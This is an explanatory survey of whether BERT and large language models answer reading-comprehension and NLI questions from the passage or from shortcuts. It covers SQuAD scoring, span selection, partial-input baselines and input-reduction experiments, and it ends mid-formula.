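# Do pre-trained language models such as BERT answer from context or from token-level shortcuts?

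## What would count as answering from context?

In computer science, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a given passage. In its extractive form, the answer is a span of words copied from the passage. In 2018, a Google team released BERT, a language model trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. After a little more training on extractive question answering, BERT scored above the human baseline on the best-known test of that task.

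Researchers still dispute whether human-level accuracy on a benchmark shows reading comprehension. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, argued that such accuracy is not proof of comprehension. They cited experiments in which planted sentences misled successful systems and many questions stayed solvable after the words were shuffled. Such results are hard to interpret without first deciding what an answer drawn from the passage would look like. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, complained that test designers rarely decide this and tend to choose question types because they seem difficult.

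Suppose a passage has two sentences: *The bridge opened in 1932. The tunnel opened in 1961.* The question is *When did the tunnel open?* A person who reads the passage answers 1961. So does a very short program, the word matcher. It counts how many of the question's content words occur in each sentence, treating "open" and "opened" as one word, and returns the first year in the sentence with the highest count. The tunnel sentence contains two of the words and the bridge sentence only one, so the program chooses the tunnel sentence. The answer alone doesn't show whether the reader or the program produced it.

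### SQuAD and its two scores

BERT became known for its results on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. The interface disabled copy and paste and reminded workers to use their own words, since a question that repeats the paragraph's wording makes the answer easy to locate. In version 1.1 every question is supposed to have an answer in its paragraph.

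Two scores measure success, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats prediction and reference as bags of words, without order, and combines precision P (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall R (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction):

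F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "in the spring of 1961" and a model returns "spring 1961". Leaving out the article "the", the reference has four words and the prediction has two, both of which are in the reference. Then P = 2/2 = 1, R = 2/4 = 0.5 and F1 = 1/1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

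On the SQuAD 1.1 test set, the human baseline is 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1. The best BERT system, an ensemble of seven models also trained on another question set, scored 87.4 and 93.2. The human baseline is probably too low because it uses only one person's answer to each question. People also disagreed mostly about whether to include inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Some of BERT's lead may therefore come from matching the annotators' habits in choosing where an answer begins and ends.

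But crude word matching cannot explain BERT's 93 F1, so any shortcut behind that score would have to be a good deal subtler. The 2016 paper included a baseline much like the word matcher, which compared each candidate's sentence with the question by shared words and word pairs. It got about 20 F1. A logistic regression with many more features got only 51, even though it found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so picking the sentence was easier than finding the answer within it.

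Guaranteeing that the paragraph contains an answer still makes the test easier to pass without reading. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, observed that a model then only has to select the span most related to the question, without checking that the text entails the answer. To fix this, they built SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to be on topic and made sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For instance, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act nearby.

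A system earns full credit on an unanswerable question by abstaining and nothing for any other response. The strongest system that the 2018 team tried had an F1 of 85.8 on version 1.1 but only 66.3 on version 2.0, where always abstaining would have scored 48.9 and people scored 89.5. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted ones, so choosing a planted answer does not by itself show a failure to read the passage. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the team checked by hand, seven had an answer.

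### How BERT selects a span

BERT is an encoder model, so it turns a text into one vector (a list of numbers) per token. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) joined the question and passage into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. Each token enters the model as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position, and the text it belongs to.

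The layers above mix these vectors by attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the design that BERT follows. For every position a layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot products of one position's query with the keys of all positions, scaled and normalised, give weights that sum to one. The new vector for that position is the sum of all the values under those weights. For the whole sequence at once,

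Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Each passage token can thus draw on every question token in a single step, and the other way round. Nothing in the sum depends on the order of its terms. Word order enters only through the position vectors, and without them *the tunnel replaced the bridge* and *the bridge replaced the tunnel* would yield the same vector for "tunnel".

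After the last layer, each token i has a final vector T_i. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) adds just two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end, and adjusts all of the model's existing weights along with them. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P_i = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_k exp(S·T_k)

with the same formula, using E, for the end. A span from token i to token j has the score

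S·T_i + E·T_j, where j ≥ i

and the model outputs the span with the highest score. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and end.

In the bridge passage, suppose that the token "1932" has a start score of 2 and an end score of 3, and that "1961" has 5 and 4. The span "1961" then scores 5 + 4 = 9, the span "1932" scores 2 + 3 = 5, and the span from "1932" to "1961" scores 2 + 4 = 6, so the model outputs "1961". A span starting at "1961" and ending at "1932" would score 5 + 3 = 8, but the condition j ≥ i excludes it because it runs backwards.

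For SQuAD 2.0, BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the classification marker. If C is the marker's final vector, the no-answer score is S·C + E·C. The model returns its best span only when that span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ, which Devlin and colleagues set on development data to maximise F1. BERT reached 83.1 F1 this way, about five points above the previous best system and six below human performance. Neither version of the rule has a separate step that checks a claim against the text, so whatever the model has extracted from the question and passage must already be in the vectors.

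### A sister task

Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise *The tunnel opened in 1961* entails *The tunnel opened before 1970*, contradicts *The tunnel opened in 1932* and leaves open *The tunnel charged a toll*.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs. They showed workers a photograph's caption without the photograph and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Tying both sentences to one scene makes it clearer when they contradict each other, because two sentences about a tunnel do so only if they concern the same tunnel. Asking for one caption of each kind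 also gives each label about a third of the data, so blind guessing is right about a third of the time.

For NLI, BERT uses only the marker's vector C, which one added layer of weights converts into a score for each label. NLI is closely related to the question answering in SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted in 2018 that a system for SQuAD 2.0 must in effect establish whether the paragraph entails that a given span is the answer.

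### Two senses of using context

A model uses context in a minimal sense if its answer depends on the passage at all, rather than only on the question or on parametric knowledge (what the model learned in training). In a more demanding sense, the answer must also depend on how the passage's words combine, not only on which words occur.

Large language models (LLMs) generate answers from a prompt, usually without training on the particular task, and their main alternative to using the passage is memory. An LLM asked when the Channel Tunnel opened can answer 1994 without being given a passage. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how LLMs use supplied text, classifies content in the output as contextual if the input entails it and as parametric otherwise. This definition has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how a model stores knowledge, but it counts a remembered 1994 as contextual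 whenever the passage also contains that date.

Passages containing false facts avoid this difficulty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists several datasets that replace a true fact with a contradicting one and record which of the two the model's answer matches. If a passage dates the Channel Tunnel to 1987 and the model answers 1987, it did not get the year from memory. These tests show how often a model follows the passage but, as the same paper points out, not which parts of the passage led to the answer.

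The word matcher would do perfectly on a test of that kind because it has no memory and takes every answer from the passage. Yet it ignores most of what the passage states. A test that exposes this has to vary how the words combine, and some variations are more demanding than others. Exchanging the two years, so that the bridge opened in 1961 and the tunnel in 1932, leaves the passage with exactly the same words. A rule that used only the passage's vocabulary would give its old answer. The word matcher correctly returns 1932 because it tracks which words share a sentence. It fails when the answer depends on the relations between words within a sentence. Given *The bridge that replaced the tunnel opened in 1961*, it returns 1961 as the tunnel's date.

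Sugawara and colleagues borrow a scale of comprehension depth from psychology. Surface structure covers words and syntax, the textbase is a set of propositions with local links between them, and the situation model is a coherent picture of what the text describes. Answering *When did the tunnel open?* requires little more than the surface structure. Answering *Which of the two could a driver have used in 1950?* requires a picture of the situation in that year, although the answer, "the bridge", is also a span of the passage.

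BERT's architecture at least permits sensitivity to how words combine. Earlier methods stored one fixed vector per word, whereas contextual models compute each word's vector from the whole input. Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2020), in *Machine Reading Comprehension*, credit this change with much of the rise in reading-comprehension scores. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect of context by computing the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, which would be 1 if context made no difference. After correcting for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions, he found that similarity was lower, on average, in higher layers, and that a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors on average.

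Some of this context affects BERT's answers. When Devlin and colleagues trained a version that could use only the context to the left of each token, F1 on SQuAD fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

None of this guarantees that the answer depends on what replaced what. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the" and "of" have some of the most context-dependent vectors, though they hardly have several meanings. A word's vector evidently varies with the words around it, whether or not its meaning changes. The output layer also uses each T_i only to compute two dot products. If swapping the roles of bridge and tunnel changes T_i by δ, that token's start score changes by S·δ, which can be zero or too small to alter the ranking even when δ is large. Fine-tuning determines which differences affect the output, and it favours any difference that predicts the answers in the training data.

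### Defining a shortcut by behaviour

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as those in real use. Some rules that fit the training data fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended rule both work on those examples, so telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training set.

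Their toy demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but fell to chance when location no longer indicated the category, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. They also cite a case involving BERT, in which the presence of the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance on a set of written arguments.

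In reading comprehension, a model that answers from context should change its answer when the relevant meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, sorting tests built from edited examples by whether the edit alters the correct answer. Either requirement alone is too easy to meet with a shortcut. A rule that always returns the last year in the passage will give the same answer after much rewording, and a rule that returns something new after any edit will look sensitive to meaning.

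| Alteration | Text | Word matcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The bridge opened in 1932. The tunnel opened in 1961. | 1961 | 1961 |
| Years exchanged | The bridge opened in 1961. The tunnel opened in 1932. | 1932 | 1932 |
| New wording, same answer | The bridge opened in 1932. Cars first drove under the river in 1961. | 1932 | 1961 |
| New meaning, similar wording | The bridge opened in 1932. The tunnel was due to open in 1961 but opened in 1964. | 1961 | 1964 |
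| New question, original passage | When did the tunnel close? | 1961 | No answer |

The word matcher would pass a test that consisted only of swapped years. Passing a test therefore excludes only the rules that would have failed it.

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) set a stricter standard. A system has human-level competence at a task if it performs the task correctly, relies predominantly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and does so consistently under changes in the data that would not trouble such a person. Their example is a passage about the philosopher Leo Strauss and the question of where the author of one of his books was born. A reader works out that "he" in "He was born in Germany" refers to Strauss. A system could reach the same answer by recognizing that "where" calls for a place and returning the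 place nearest to "born".

Their demand for relevant information concerns what produced the answer, not just how the model behaves. Researchers usually check this with saliency scores, which estimate how much each token mattered but do not always reflect the model's actual decision process. The behavioural definition is easier to apply, but it cannot distinguish between two models that respond alike to every alteration anyone has tried.

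It also leaves some room for judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and they say a good test needs a well-defined intended solution, which white noise lacks. Badly scrambled text may lack one too. They recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result, but they add that neural networks can acquire such abilities.

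### From encoders to large language models

Most of the classic experiments tested encoder models fine-tuned on a single dataset. The LLMs of 2026 write their answers instead of scoring spans, so BERT's selection rule does not describe them. They usually get no training on the particular task, so they are less likely to pick up one dataset's quirks, though their training text may have included the benchmark. They also have far more parametric knowledge, which makes it more urgent to check whether an answer depends on the passage at all.

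Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated encoder-era tests with corrupted input on eight LLMs. Whatever their size, the models that answered directly behaved much like the fine-tuned encoders. Only a model that reasoned before answering behaved differently. *Lost-in-the-Later* reported in 2025 that reasoning models drew on the supplied context even less than other models did. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how models respond to corrupted input and the second concerns how much of their output the input supports. Neither could have been inferred from BERT's results, so a shortcut found in an encoder is a hypothesis about an LLM until someone tests it there.

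## How often can the answer be guessed from part of the input?

A simple way to look for shortcuts in a dataset is to hide part of the input that a reader would need and count how many questions a model still answers correctly. A model restricted this way is called a partial-input baseline. In NLI, it is usually given the hypothesis without the premise. In reading comprehension, it is given either the question or the passage, but not both.

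Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers reduce every training and test example to one part of the input, then train and test a new model on the reduced examples. If the model scores well above chance, that part gives away answers it should not. Reading the examples one by one would rarely reveal this, because artefacts only show up in aggregate. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, mention one example, the word "sleeping", which crowdworkers often used when they had to contradict a premise.

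### Hiding the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested five reading-comprehension datasets by hiding either the question or the passage from strong models that slightly predate BERT. They replaced the hidden part with random material so that they didn't have to change the models' design. They hid the questions by pairing passages with questions at random. When the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they hid the passage by replacing it with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it.

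In two of the datasets, models could often guess the answer from part of the input. bAbI consists of 20 tasks built from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models that saw only the passage got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the tasks, and on one task they scored 60%, compared with 39% for the model that also saw the question. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), a model reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses which of ten candidate words is missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. This is understandable, since the sentence with the gap already limits which verbs fit. But a stronger model also got 50.6% of missing names right without the story, compared with 74.9% with it. Random guessing would give 10%.

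Kaushik and Lipton thought that SQuAD and CNN, a dataset of news articles, were better constructed. CNN replaces names with anonymous markers, so a model cannot use what it has learned about particular people. Accuracy on CNN fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and 25.6% without the passage. On SQuAD 1.1, F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. The 4.0 is partly due to the format, because a model that must copy its answer from the passage can do very little when the passage is replaced with gibberish.

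Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, on complete questions and cut only the test questions. They shortened "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who was", then to "Who", then to nothing. Their scores therefore show how a model trained on complete questions responds to shortened ones, whereas a partial-input baseline measures how much a model could learn from the fragment.

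They did this for five extractive datasets, training a separate model on each: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts), Natural Questions (Google searches), QuAC (questions one crowdworker asked another) and NewsQA (questions about CNN articles). For comparison, they wrote two rules that use software for recognising names and dates. The first-word rule returns the first person named in the passage if the question starts with "who", the first date for "when", the first location for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The person rule always returns the first person named. All the scores are F1.

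| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question | First-word rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

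On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 49.5 when given no question, which was better than when given half of one. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to unanswerable questions. Always abstaining scores 48.9 on the official test set, so BERT could have reached its score by abstaining almost every time.

Sen and Saffari describe 49.5 as 65% of the original score, which makes the model look much better at guessing than it was. It is more informative to calculate retention, the share of the above-chance score that remains after the input has been altered. If 48.9 counts as chance, retention is

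(49.5 − 48.9) / (75.6 − 48.9) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. This is approximate, because Sen and Saffari used the development set. All five datasets contain unanswerable questions, so abstaining may also have inflated the other scores in the no-question column.

Natural Questions provides better evidence of a shortcut. BERT scored 50.3 when given only the first word of each question, compared with 73.5 when given the full question. The first-word rule, which requires no comprehension, scored 35.9. The passages in Sen and Saffari's version average only 96 words, so they may often contain just one possible date or person. On NewsQA, where passages average 709 words, the same rule scored 11.3.

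### Exam questions without the text

In multiple-choice tests, a model can also look for clues by comparing the options. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on RACE, a large collection of English exam questions for Chinese school students. They then removed parts of the input from both training and testing. They did the same with OneStopQA, a test they had written to be hard to guess. Each of its questions has one wrong option that reflects a misreading of the crucial part of the passage, one that uses information from elsewhere in the passage, and one that sounds plausible but has no support in the text.

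| What the model or person saw | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa: everything | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa: no passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa: no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa: options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| People: no passage | about 39% | about 32% |

Random guessing gives 25%, so RoBERTa without the passage achieved 38% of the full model's above-chance score on RACE and 20% on OneStopQA. The careful writing of OneStopQA reduced the problem but did not remove it. The high scores without the question are harder to interpret, because the passage in OneStopQA always supports the correct option. A model can pick the option that agrees with the text, but doing that well takes some reading comprehension.

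OneStopQA also marks the part of the passage that each answer depends on. When Berzak and colleagues deleted only that part, accuracy fell to 41.1%, 3.9 points above the score with no passage, so the rest of the passage evidently helped little.

### When the cue is in one sentence

The best-known BERT result to be explained away by a partial-input baseline comes from a test of argument comprehension. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test that gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, the unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. For example, given the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", the model must choose between the warrants "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google".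 BERT got 77% right in its best run, three points below people without training in the task.

The word "not", mentioned earlier as a shortcut in this test, was the strongest single cue. Niven and Kao measured each cue in two ways. Coverage is the share of examples in which the cue occurs in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is how often that warrant is the correct one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" and otherwise flips a coin would be right in

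0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57% of cases. BERT must have used other cues too, because a version that saw only the warrants reached 71%. It had no argument to assess.

Niven and Kao accounted for the missing six points by adding the gains from restoring the reason (four points) and the claim (two). This is weak evidence, since it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition and the runs varied a lot. In a second, much more convincing experiment, they copied every test example, negated the claim in the copy and made the other warrant the correct one. Each pair of warrants then appeared twice with opposite answers, so any rule that used only the warrants would score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples and given the complete input, scored 53% at best, so it had evidently relied on the warrants even when the reason and claim were available. Niven and Kao concluded that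 BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, although it had only 1,210 training examples to learn from.

### Two paragraphs that were not needed

HotpotQA tests whether a model can combine information from different paragraphs. Each question comes with two paragraphs that are supposed to be needed to answer it and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that read each paragraph separately and returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. The model could not connect two paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

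One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

People can also answer from part of the input. On 200 questions that linked two paragraphs in this way, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two linked paragraphs. The team also examined 100 such questions and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, and 26 contained more detail than was needed to find the answer. The single-paragraph model performed close to chance, as it should have, on questions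 such as which of two writers was born first when the dates were in separate paragraphs.

Choosing better distractors was difficult. When Min and colleagues picked distractor paragraphs that led their model to wrong answers, its F1 dropped to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.1.

### Large language models that see only the options

An LLM can be tested by leaving the question out of the prompt, without training a new model. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four LLMs only the answer options, along with a few solved examples in the same format. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common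 answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

To check whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, the team gave them each question with either four copies of the correct option or four blanks. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none did noticeably better than the baseline. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, though the test would not detect a model that had seen the options in a different order.

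Newer models also guess well without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 LLMs in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in most of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

The models' written reasoning suggests how they guessed. Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong. In other cases, the models guessed the hidden question and answered that. When they did this on ARC, the guessed question matched the real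 one 83% of the time when the model chose the correct option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The written reasoning passed several consistency checks, but it may not describe how the models reached their answers.

A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes work out the question from them, which is a much more legitimate way to find the answer than spotting the odd one out. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a shortcut only if models chose the right option without the question and reconstructed a different question from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the estimated share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Removing the shortcut questions from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten LLMs.

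The 6% may be too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to infer a missing question may be remembering it. These benchmarks have no passage, apart from the short texts that HellaSwag's options continue, so the results show that LLMs are good at guessing but not that they ignore a passage when they have one.

### World knowledge

Some questions are easy to guess because the answer is common knowledge. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained ELECTRA, another encoder model, on three datasets with the passages removed. Each question had four options. ELECTRA scored 57% on RACE++ (an extended version of RACE), 69% on COSMOSQA, which tests common sense, and 52% on ReClor, which tests logical reasoning.

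The model trained on RACE++ without passages scored 54% on COSMOSQA, also without passages, so it had learned something more general than the quirks of RACE++. Other combinations of training and test sets transferred poorly. The model trained on ReClor, for example, scored only 31% on RACE++, not much better than guessing.

Liusie and colleagues measured the model's confidence on each question by its effective number of options,

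N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the probability the model gives to each option. If all four are equally likely, H = 2 and N = 4. If the model has eliminated two options and cannot decide between the others, H = 1 and N = 2. One question in RACE++ asks for the name of Mina's sister, which allows anyone to rule out the boys' names.

Three graduate students then answered questions from RACE++ without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most confident and 32% on the 100 where it was least confident. On the high-confidence questions, at least, the model's success did not depend on patterns that only a machine could find. These questions are still poor tests of reading, because people can usually answer them without the passage.

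In the STARC experiments, by contrast, RoBERTa and the human participants both guessed correctly on the same 18% of RACE questions. That is about the overlap expected if their successes were unrelated, given their individual success rates (0.47 × 0.39). Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had picked up statistical patterns that people do not notice. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Liusie and colleagues chose the questions on which their model was most and least certain. World knowledge clearly explains some successful guesses, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them.

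### A shortcut the full model might not take

A partial-input baseline is a separate model trained on only part of the input, so it has to guess. A model trained on the complete input might learn the same shortcuts or might learn to use all of it, and we can't tell which from the baseline's score.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. On the caption-based NLI dataset described earlier, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They selected examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new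 premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

A model that used only the hypothesis would give its old answer and be wrong. The ordinary RoBERTa model averaged 73% accuracy on the 300 edited examples from this dataset. A model that counted words and short phrases in both sentences got only 16%, so the edits had not introduced an obvious new cue. RoBERTa did worse when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% of those examples right.

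Srikanth and Rudinger tested one model on 600 hand-edited examples, half of them from a related task, which is too little evidence to support the claim in their title. Elazar and colleagues automated the test and got a more mixed result. They replaced the premise or passage with one from an unrelated example and counted how often the model dropped its original answer, as it should. BERT-base did so 98.0% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, but only 74.6% of the time on MNLI, an NLI dataset. On MNLI, it therefore kept about a quarter of its judgements that a premise entailed or contradicted a hypothesis, even though the new premise was irrelevant.

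GPT-3 showed the same weakness on MNLI, and adding solved examples to the prompt made it worse. It changed its answer in 92.9% of cases with instructions alone, but in only 62% with nine examples, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. Reliance on the hypothesis varied widely across datasets for both fine-tuned models and LLMs.

Researchers who study AI agents now make the same distinction. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that read a record of an agent's actions and judge what went wrong. It moves a suspected cue within the record but leaves the actual error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

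### What a failed baseline can miss

A low score on partial input doesn't guarantee clean data either. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis. An A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F, and neutral if it had D. They arranged the other combinations so that every letter occurred equally often with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence therefore has to guess, even though the two letters together are enough to get every answer right without understanding the text.

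They also found a natural example in the caption-based NLI data. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which cut errors by 15% (4.5 of 29.9 points). Given the word "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly chose contradiction. In the training captions, children near cameras tend to be smiling.

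This weakens the favourable verdict on SQuAD. Kaushik and Lipton showed that the question alone and the passage alone reveal little, but the word matcher from the bridge example needs both. On their tests, which supply only one, it would do as badly as a model that understands the text. It could also pass Elazar and colleagues' test if it abstained whenever the question and passage shared few words. They acknowledge that a model relying on lexical overlap could score almost perfectly.

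## What do models do when the words are scrambled or removed?

Some shortcuts use a few words from both the question and the passage, so hiding all of either one cannot expose them. Researchers can look for these shortcuts by deleting some of the words or shuffling them until people can no longer make sense of the text. The resulting text is usually called unnatural input. If a model still answers correctly, it did not need the information that was lost, at least for that question.

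### Questions cut down to a word or two

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from an empty question to the real one and adds up each word's effect on the probability of the answer along the way. For word i,

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

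where x stands for the question's word vectors, x′ for those of the empty question, and F for the probability of the answer. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total difference that the question made.

The team studied three models, none of them BERT, which answered questions about images, tables and passages. The image model was sensitive to the words in a question, but often to the wrong ones. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast they were speaking. When the team replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet", the model repeated 75.6% of its originally correct answers. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 35.5% when every question began with "in not a lot of words", a phrase that should not affect the answer.

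In the most quoted result from this work, the image model kept more than half of its accuracy with every word except "color" deleted from every question. Most of that success came from guessing a likely answer from the picture, since the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from the words that seemed to matter least. They defined a word's importance as the confidence a model loses when that word disappears:

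g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

where f is the probability of the model's original answer y. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the scores and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. A wider search over several deletion orders finds even shorter fragments.

One SQuAD passage describes how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave practice sites for two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", which left no way to tell which team the question meant. Even so, the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 through the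 deletions that reduced the question to "Where did practice Super?", and fell to 0.5 or less only when the next word was removed.

On average, 2.3 words of each SQuAD question remained, and 1.5 words of each hypothesis in the caption-based NLI data. Crowdworkers scored 80.6 F1 on a sample of the original questions and 31.7 on the reduced versions. They also had almost no preference between these fragments and random ones of the same length.

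The search that produces these fragments stops before the model's answer changes, so the model is as accurate on them as on the full questions. Its accuracy would be much lower on arbitrary fragments, as BERT's was on SQuAD 2.0 when Sen and Saffari gave it only the first word of each question.

Feng and colleagues attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for being confident in the right answer but doesn't teach it to be less confident when it sees only a fragment. They found the same behaviour in versions of the model saved early in training, so overfitting late in training cannot fully explain it. Cues in the data probably played a part too, since a differently designed NLI model chose the same label for 81.3% of 150 reduced hypotheses.

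To reduce the overconfidence, they trained the models further on an objective with two terms:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

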